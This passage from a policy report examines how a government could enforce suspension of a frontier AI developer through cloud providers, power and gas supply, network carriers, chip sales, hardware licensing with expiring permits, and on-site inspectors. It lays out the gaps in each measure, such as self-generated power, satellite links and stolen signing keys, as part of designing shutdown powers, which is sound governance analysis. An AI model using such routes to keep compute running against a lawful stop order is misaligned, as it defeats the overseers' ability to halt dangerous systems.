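This calculation covers all of the developer's training together, but a particular run may lose no time. The 38,000-chip run described earlier would have needed about 3% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. A developer left with 40% of its compute could prioritize that run and postpone its other research, provided it had a recent checkpoint and enough connected chips. An order would have had to stop about 97% of Anthropic's compute to leave it with fewer than 38,000 H100 equivalents.

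The remaining 40% might also be enough to serve every customer. Anthropic estimated that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If serving customers took a similar share of its computing power, say 30%, Anthropic could keep its whole public service running after the cut, possibly without customers noticing. It would have 10% of its original compute left for research and training, down from 70%, so that work would take seven times as long.

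OpenAI would have had less compute to spare. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If it had only 40% of its compute left, it would have had to cut its service by about a fifth even if it stopped all research, because serving its users took about 50%.

The developer would choose what to give up, as it would under a cap on compute. It could keep a dangerous public model online and cut research that nobody had objected to.

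### Why training is easier to stop than inference

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks, but running a finished model takes far fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the two-terabyte model described earlier. Because the calculations also need memory, running one copy might take 32 chips. The 38,000-chip training run uses almost 1,200 times as many.

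Copies of a finished model also work independently, so a developer can run them in different buildings or countries. Forty percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 476,000 H100s, enough for nearly 15,000 copies. A service with millions of users might need thousands of copies, but a research team using a model internally might need only a handful. One small cloud company not bound by the order could supply the machines for that team.

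An order to providers is best suited to stopping a very large training run, as long as it covers almost all of the developer's compute. It can shrink a public service, but it can't be relied on to end the developer's internal use of its models.

Training may also become harder to stop. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a developer might train a strong model on fewer than 38,000 chips. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, involves generating many trial answers, which is inference work that a developer can spread over several sites.

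### Weights that somebody else holds

A provider can block access only to the copies of a model on its own disks. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can still run the model even after providers close the developer's accounts. So can a business partner that already holds a copy, or anyone who has stolen one.

The models can run on plenty of other hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It lists companies running openly released models among the likely users of the rest.

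A government could order the large cloud providers to remove a published model from the ready-made models they offer, but customers who rent servers could still load the weights themselves. Stopping them would require banning the model and having some way to search for it, which is a much larger undertaking than suspending one developer. A suspension therefore has to come before the weights are published to have much effect on who can use the model.

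### Data centers in other countries

The best public map of cloud accelerators is now three years old. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centers) that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023, and checked which Nvidia chips customers could use in each.

The study found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, so most countries had none. Of these regions, 101 in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The newest chips were much more concentrated, with the H100 offered in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Outside the United States and China, 15 countries had the older A100. The study calls countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with chips better suited to running finished models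 the "Compute South".

The census counted places, not chips, and it left out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so the real American lead was probably larger than the count shows. None of them would or could give numbers, because cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential. A regulator would need legal power to demand these numbers before it could calculate how far an order would reach abroad.

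All six companies are American or Chinese, and they run 52 GPU regions outside those two countries. An American law could bind an American cloud company wherever its machines are, but its foreign subsidiaries must also obey local courts. The EU already forbids companies incorporated there, including subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU extended that prohibition to an American cut-off order, Amazon's Irish or German subsidiary would have to break either American or EU law.

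A country that hosts data centers can also have power over an American developer that uses them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that controlling compute could help countries influence a developer when they neither host the company nor have a large enough market to sway it. The Netherlands could order a data center near Amsterdam to stop serving a developer, but the developer could keep using data centers in Texas.

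Foreign-owned cloud providers are harder for the U.S. government to control. Nscale, a British company, has a multibillion-dollar agreement with Anthropic (Deutscher, September 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). Meta has a $3 billion contract with Amsterdam-based Nebius. The U.S. government could issue a binding order to such a company covering its machines in the United States. For machines elsewhere, it would need a foreign government's help or commercial leverage, such as the company's need for more Nvidia chips.

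The owner's nationality matters less if the data center is in the United States. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own a new company that develops and operates data centers for Anthropic. The company will focus first on American sites, where American law would apply to it despite its foreign owners.

### Would customers move to other countries' clouds?

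The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models made this a practical question for America's allies, although it did not cut off anyone's computing power. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported five days later that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, called the off switch an investment risk for provinces counting on data centers.

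Building data centers in Canada would not have kept Fable online there, because Anthropic controlled the model and withdrew it everywhere. The machines would still have worked, but their operators would have had no permission to run Fable on them. To be independent of such an order, a country would need both the computers and a model that an American company could not withdraw.

Heim and colleagues expected that oversight through compute providers might make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. Each cut-off could persuade more customers to choose a non-American cloud, until American orders could stop much less of the world's computing. The usual reply is that customers have few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start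 of 2024.

The reply is convincing over the length of a suspension. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 5.8 million were outside those five companies. A developer the size of OpenAI would need 30% of that remainder, much of which is in China or already in use. Supply was also tight in 2026, when hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in the first few months.

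This argument is less convincing over ten years, or for smaller customers. A hospital or a ministry needs a tiny fraction of the computing power OpenAI uses and could get it from a European cloud today. But new clouds also need chips, and American companies design most of those chips, so the United States could attach conditions to their sale, as it already does with China. Imposing such conditions on allies would give them another reason to develop their own chips.

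How much an order worries foreign customers would depend on its design. The June order discriminated by nationality, which gave every foreign customer reason to think it could be next. A Canadian ministry should worry much less about an order that named one American developer, followed a published finding and could be appealed, though it would still worry if its own services ran on that developer's model.

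### Compared with an order to the developer

An order to the developer can legally require it to stop the work on all its compute, including machines it owns, leases or rents from a foreign cloud. The order does not have to list the machines. But it works only if the developer complies or a court can force it to.

A provider order has the opposite weakness, since it can work without the developer's cooperation but only on machines whose operators are bound. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer obeys, and that the government turns to the providers only if it refuses. On average, the two orders together stop this share of its compute:

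0.9 + (0.1 × reach)

If an order to providers can reach 95% of a developer's compute, as it might for OpenAI, the average share stopped rises from 90% with the developer order alone to 99.5%. If it can reach only 10%, as it might for SpaceXAI, the average rises only to 91%. Even these figures make the provider order look more effective than it is, because an average doesn't show how much compute a partial stop can leave running.

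They also assume that both developers are equally likely to obey. A company that runs its own machines has less to fear from a cut-off and might be more willing to refuse. The government would then be more likely to need the providers' help with that company, even though the providers control less of its computing power.

A foreign developer such as Alibaba might ignore a US government order, so an order to its compute providers could be the only one with any effect. It would cut off any compute Alibaba rented from companies subject to US law, but the machines in Alibaba's own data centers in China would keep running.

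## Developers that own their data centers

When a developer runs its own data centers, an order to cut off its computing power goes to the same company the regulator is trying to stop. Suppose Google's AI lab lost its license. The regulator could order Google's data center division to stop supplying the lab, but both answer to the same chief executive. The regulator would need this order only if Google had already disobeyed the order suspending the lab's license, and Google could disobey this one too.

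The second order might still help, because it could put data center managers under a personal legal duty. A manager who faces prison for leaving the machines on may be more willing to shut them off than a lab director who has spent two years on the model. But this relies on people inside the company, and the main reason to use a provider order is to avoid relying on them.

### Treating internal supply like a sale

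Heim and colleagues' proposal covered companies that supply computing power to their own AI labs, so Meta would have to keep records on its lab, as Amazon would on Anthropic. They thought these companies needed extra supervision because provider and developer both profit from rapid AI progress, which creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." They suggested outside scrutiny, additional reporting and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they considered rules like those that keep banks sound, to make providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

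They also raised the possibility of licensing the compute providers themselves, as governments license operators of other critical infrastructure. Spot checks and a registry of chip sales would help the regulator find undeclared clusters. A provider that broke the rules could lose its license or its access to the newest chips.

A developer that owns its data centers can fill some of the four roles assigned to cloud providers better than others. It can guard its model's weights as well as a cloud company can, but its records are less trustworthy. When Amazon bills Anthropic, each has a reason to object if the number of chip-hours is wrong, but nobody at Google loses money if the internal figure is too low. A regulator could compare the company's figures with chip sales and electricity bills. For the other two roles, verification and enforcement, the company would have to check its own compliance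 and punish its own violations.

Licensing data centers would help most before any dispute begins, while a company is still seeking permission to open a cluster. The regulator can then require access for inspectors, sealed power meters, and a shutdown procedure that the company has tested. Once a company has refused to stop, suspending its data center license adds little, because the company can ignore that suspension too.

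The threat would also be hard to believe in Google's case, because its data centers run search, email and other companies' businesses. The license would need to cover AI clusters separately, so that a regulator could suspend a cluster without shutting down Gmail.

### The suppliers that remain

A developer that owns its data center still depends on outside suppliers for electricity, network connections, repairs and new chips. None of them controls the computers through a customer account, so each can only withhold what it supplies, which is a cruder measure.

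| Supplier | What a cut-off stops | How soon | Who else it hurts | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building landlord | Every machine in the building | Minutes, or longer with backup power | Other tenants | A new law or a court order |
| Maintenance contractor | Repairs | Weeks to months | Few others | A new law that overrides the contract |
| Electricity company | Every machine without its own generation | Minutes to about two days | Anyone renting machines at the site | A new law, since utilities normally have to serve customers |
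| Gas supplier | On-site turbines | Probably minutes to hours | Other users of the turbines' power | A new law, and perhaps federal approval |
| Network carrier | Public access to the model | Minutes | Other services at the site | A new law outside wartime |
| Chip maker | Expansion and some repairs | Months | The chip maker, which loses sales | A new law for domestic sales |

A developer that owns its building has no landlord who could cut off its power. If a developer leases its building, as OpenAI plans to do from SB Energy, the landlord could cut power to the halls. The landlord would have to do so with the tenant's staff inside, and could face a claim for breach of the lease.

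Having maintenance contractors stop work would do little to shut down the chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused about 220 of them. If every one of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips. At that rate, it would lose about 2% during a 90-day suspension without repairs. A cooling failure could stop a whole hall within minutes, but a regulator can't control when one happens.

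### Electricity and the Colossus 2 site

Cutting off electricity looks like the best alternative, because no computer runs without it and a developer can't hide how much a large cluster uses. But even at an ordinary data center, cutting the grid connection may take a while to work, because many have batteries and enough diesel to run generators for a day or two.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, on the southern edge of Memphis, is a harder case. Cleanview, which tracks data centers, puts the cluster at roughly 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 accelerators. In mid-May 2026 it had no utility power. An estimated 59 gas turbines at an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, supplied about 1.3 gigawatts across the state line. Scientific American reports that SpaceXAI brought in its own generation because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable. By July the plant's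 capacity had reached about 1.775 gigawatts.

An order to the local electricity company in May would therefore not have stopped anything at Colossus 2. The regulator would have had to give an order to someone in the turbines' supply chain.

One candidate is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines. SemiAnalysis describes a plan to put about 900 megawatts of turbines into a joint venture in which Solaris holds 50.1%. If all of those turbines went to Southaven, they would make up about half of the July capacity. An order to the joint venture would work only if its staff ran the turbines or could get in to switch them off.

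Stopping half the plant would not achieve much anyway. Dividing 1.3 gigawatts by 550,000 accelerators gives about 2.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, so the remaining 875 megawatts could power roughly 370,000 accelerators. Based on total processing performance, the 38,000-chip training run described earlier would need about 16,700 of these newer chips, which would use about 40 megawatts. SemiAnalysis counted seven 35-megawatt turbines at the site, and slightly more than one of them could supply that much power.

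Cutting off the gas would be more effective. Turbines normally draw from a pipeline and have little fuel stored nearby, so they should stop soon after the gas does, unless they can burn another fuel. SemiAnalysis also shows large Tesla batteries, called Megapacks, near Colossus 2. These batteries typically last a few hours at full output, but could run a small part of the cluster for much longer. An interstate pipeline company generally needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before it abandons a service, so a statute on gas cut-offs would have to make an exception to that requirement.

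Air permits already offer an indirect way to stop the turbines. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, sent the company a notice of intent to sue that called its turbines unpermitted, and the civil rights organization NAACP sued in April. Mississippi had allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. In March it also approved 41 turbines with a capacity of up to 1.2 gigawatts, according to *Musk’s xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi* (Oladimeji, 2026). A judge who ordered only unpermitted turbines to stop could leave most of the plant running. Clean air cases also take months, and a regulator that used one to stop a dangerous model would have to justify the order by the turbines' pollution rather than the model's danger.

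Cutting off grid power may become a better way to enforce a suspension. Hardiman reports in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that the company has asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to supply more electricity directly to the Colossus 2 campus. The federal government owns TVA, so it would be asking its own utility to cut off a customer, but it would still need legal grounds. Utilities disconnect customers who don't pay or who endanger the network, and a 2025 Texas law lets grid operators cut off very large new users during a power shortage. Failing an AI safety test is not one of these grounds. SpaceXAI could also keep its turbines as a backup.

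A power cut might also hit the wrong company. The older Colossus 1 does use the grid. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes 150 megawatts from the Memphis utility and TVA, plus 150 megawatts of batteries for outages. The Memphis utility buys its electricity from TVA (Fortune, 2025), so an order to cut power could go to either. But Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 since May 2026, so switching it off to punish SpaceXAI would mostly stop Claude. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, so cutting all power there would still hit a company whose license was in good standing.

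### Cutting the network

A network carrier could disconnect a data center in minutes by turning off its fiber connections. Users would lose the chatbot, and the developer would find it harder to move its weights elsewhere, though a two-terabyte model fits on a portable drive. A training run that spans several sites would stop or slow down, but one inside a single building would continue, because the chips exchange results over the building's own cables and the training data is usually already there. Staff could also travel to the site and keep using the model internally.

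SpaceXAI has an unusual way around a carrier, since its parent company runs the Starlink satellite network. Text needs very little capacity. If a million people received answers at the same moment, each at 400 characters a second, the total would be

1,000,000 × 400 × 8 = 3.2 billion bits per second.

That is 3.2 gigabits, excluding overhead, which a satellite network could plausibly carry. The order would have to cover Starlink to close this gap, and Starlink belongs to the same company as the developer.

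The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. In peacetime, ordering carriers to disconnect a developer would probably take a new law like Britain's Online Safety Act. Disconnection suits a suspension meant to stop public use of a model, but it does almost nothing to prevent training or use by the developer's own staff.

### Refusing to sell more chips

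A chip maker cannot switch off chips it has already sold. It could refuse to deliver new ones, replace broken ones or supply software updates. If competitors double their compute in a year and the suspended developer adds nothing, it falls to half their level. That is a serious penalty, but it would not stop the developer quickly in an emergency.

Export controls don't cover domestic sales, so this would also require a new law. Google is again a special case because it designs its own accelerators. The regulator would have to go to the companies that help Google develop or manufacture them, some of which are in Taiwan.

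### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware-based licensing would put the switch inside the chip. An accelerator would need a fresh permit every so often and would slow down or stop without one. In the simplest design:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key of its own and a copy of the regulator's public key.
2. The chip sends its identity and a random number to a licensing server.
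3. The server checks that the developer's license is valid and returns a signed permit with an expiry date. The random number prevents the developer from using an old permit again.
4. The chip checks the signature and keeps working until the permit expires.

The regulator would suspend a developer by no longer renewing its permits. Nobody would need to enter the building or find the right power line, and other companies' chips at the same site would keep running.

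A suspension takes effect faster when permits are shorter. If permits last 30 days and expire on different dates, the average chip runs for another 15 days after the suspension. With daily permits, the average falls to 12 hours. Renewing permits for 550,000 chips every day means issuing about six a second, which is easy for a server. But if that server failed for more than a day, every chip that relied on it would stop, including those of developers that had done nothing wrong.

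No accelerator on the market in 2026 is known to have a lock that keeps it from running without a government's permission, although some of the technology for one exists. The H100 can prove its identity with a secret key, and Intel has sold server processors with features that buyers unlock by paying for a license. The hard part is making the lock resist an owner who has the chip in its own building, excellent engineers and months to work on it. Chips already in use lack such a lock. A software update might add one to some of them, but the owner would have to install the update.

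Congress has been considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would fight smuggling by making exporters keep track of advanced chips abroad. An August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require a mechanism for verifying a chip's location before anyone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere it shouldn't be. The House text allows a year for these rules to start, while the Senate version allows 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

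The mechanism may be outside the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that operate the chips, and location checks by ping, which measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) points to a demonstration of this method on H100s.

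A location check doesn't turn a chip off, and the bill's export rules would not apply to chips that Nvidia sells directly to SpaceXAI in Memphis. The Senate version also has a later phase of stronger "secondary protections", which might eventually lead to chips that can be disabled, but these too would cover only exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By mid-July, its supporters expected the Senate's defense bill to include it (Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Congress was still considering chip controls for the defense bill in early December.

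Nvidia opposes any remote switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a failed American plan in the 1990s for encryption that the government could unlock. He rejected the comparison with features that find or erase a lost phone, since the phone's owner controls those. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up, because Chinese officials had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in chips it sold in China.

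Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check is not a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This seems right for a ping that reveals only a distance, but it does not address Nvidia's objection to a chip that someone else can stop.

How serious that objection is depends on the design. If chips are built to shut down on command, whoever steals the command key can turn off chips around the world at once. With expiring permits, a thief who stole the signing key could keep a suspended developer's chips running but could not stop anyone else's. To stop other developers' chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until their permits expired. Longer permits make that attack harder and a legitimate suspension slower. Requiring two separate organizations to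 sign each permit would make a stolen key less useful, but a failure at either organization could then block renewals.

Reber's argument is strongest for chips in hospitals, banks and military systems, and a law could exempt those chips and cover only large AI clusters. The owner would then have a reason to claim that its chips were exempt. A further problem is that Google would be designing the lock on its own chips, so an outside laboratory would have to test whether Google had left itself a way to unlock them.

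### Inspectors and forced entry

A regulator could station inspectors at a data center without waiting for new chips. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at American nuclear power plants, where resident inspectors watch the operators but don't run the reactor. At an AI cluster, inspectors could read the power meters, talk to staff and check whether a training run had really stopped. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Ten people could fill two such posts, at a trivial cost compared with that of a data center with half a million accelerators.

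Inspectors would find out quickly if a developer was ignoring an order, but the government would need a court to force it to comply. A judge could authorize US marshals to enter the building with engineers and switch off the equipment, if a statute gave the judge grounds. This might take several hours to several days. Because they would be on site, they could shut down the equipment whether its power came from turbines or the grid. The engineers would need to know the site, since the cooling has to keep running for a while after the chips stop, and a careless shutdown could damage equipment or delete files.

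The inspection also has to be lawful. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, and in 2015 it named only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Assuming that frontier AI is a fifth would be risky. A license could require the developer to give inspectors regular access, and the regulator could get a warrant if the developer refused entry.

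When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation commonly takes it over on a Friday evening and restores service to customers by Monday, often through another bank. A court could similarly put someone else in charge of a defiant developer's data centers. Most employees would stay and work under the new manager, so marshals would not have to operate the equipment themselves. However, a takeover is far more intrusive than a suspension.

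For a site such as Colossus 2, inspectors and a prepared court application look better in 2026 than withholding electricity or chips, because the building can't be moved and no new technology is needed. Forced entry is less practical against Google, whose accelerators are spread across many data centers, some abroad. If hardware-based licensing ever became reliable, it would have its greatest advantage against such a developer, since one server could stop issuing permits to all the sites on the same day.

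### When the provider owns part of the developer

Anthropic and Amazon are separate companies, so a provider order to Amazon isn't simply an order to Anthropic. But Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $161 billion at the November offering price, and Google owns 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Both also take a fee when their cloud customers buy Claude. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

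Neither company controls Anthropic through its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, explains that the strategic partners mainly hold non-voting stock, while the co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon therefore can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, even though it has a lot of money at stake.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to enforce a suspension leniently. If a suspension cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. That is more than 800 days of fines at the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day. Amazon could also lose rent. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with it over ten years, or about $30 million a day. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the machines, but it would surely dispute a bill for machines Amazon had barred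 it from using. A penalty based only on the provider's revenue from the developer, as suggested earlier, would not account for the much larger loss on the shares.

Amazon could protect its investment without defying an order. It could ask the regulator to clarify a sentence in the order, take its time finding accounts held by the developer's subsidiaries, or decide that the order didn't cover an ambiguous cluster. A provider with no stake in the developer might do the same for a valuable customer, but Amazon has more to gain from each day of delay.

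Cloud providers that compete with a developer also have an interest in enforcing too much. Anthropic warns in its final prospectus, Lichtenberg reports, that its cloud partners may favor their own computing needs or those of competitors they have invested in, and may learn things about Anthropic's business that help their competing products. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion in cloud commitments in October, of which at least $389.9 billion was with Amazon, Google's parent, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. All four develop models themselves, so Anthropic depends on competitors for about 82% of the cloud computing it has agreed to buy.

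The June 2026 order is the closest thing to a test of these conflicts, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, but cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* attributes the order to other companies as well.

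None of this shows that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and lost Fable from its own catalog, which makes that motive seem unlikely. Still, Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and a regulator would struggle to persuade Anthropic's customers that the warning was unrelated to competition. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that government control of releases could limit them to a few companies' models. It also disclosed that "Andrew", evidently the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

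A provider can be a good source of evidence about its customer because few outsiders know the customer's model as well. The regulator should accept a provider's reports but have an independent laboratory repeat the tests, and it should publish the provider's financial interests along with the suspension order. The list of accounts and the fixed deadlines recommended earlier would also help protect the developer from a hostile provider and the public from one that favors the developer. Heim and colleagues would go further and use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

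SpaceX has the clearest reason to welcome a suspension of Anthropic. It trains a competing model, and the compute that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 equals about 44% of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to a CNBC report cited by Your AI Reference (2026). SpaceX also has a reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant, because it would lose the rent if it took the machines back. But if a suspension allowed SpaceX to end the contract at once, it could start its own training run on those machines the next morning. Giving Anthropic first claim on the machines after the suspension, as suggested earlier, would make taking them over much less attractive.
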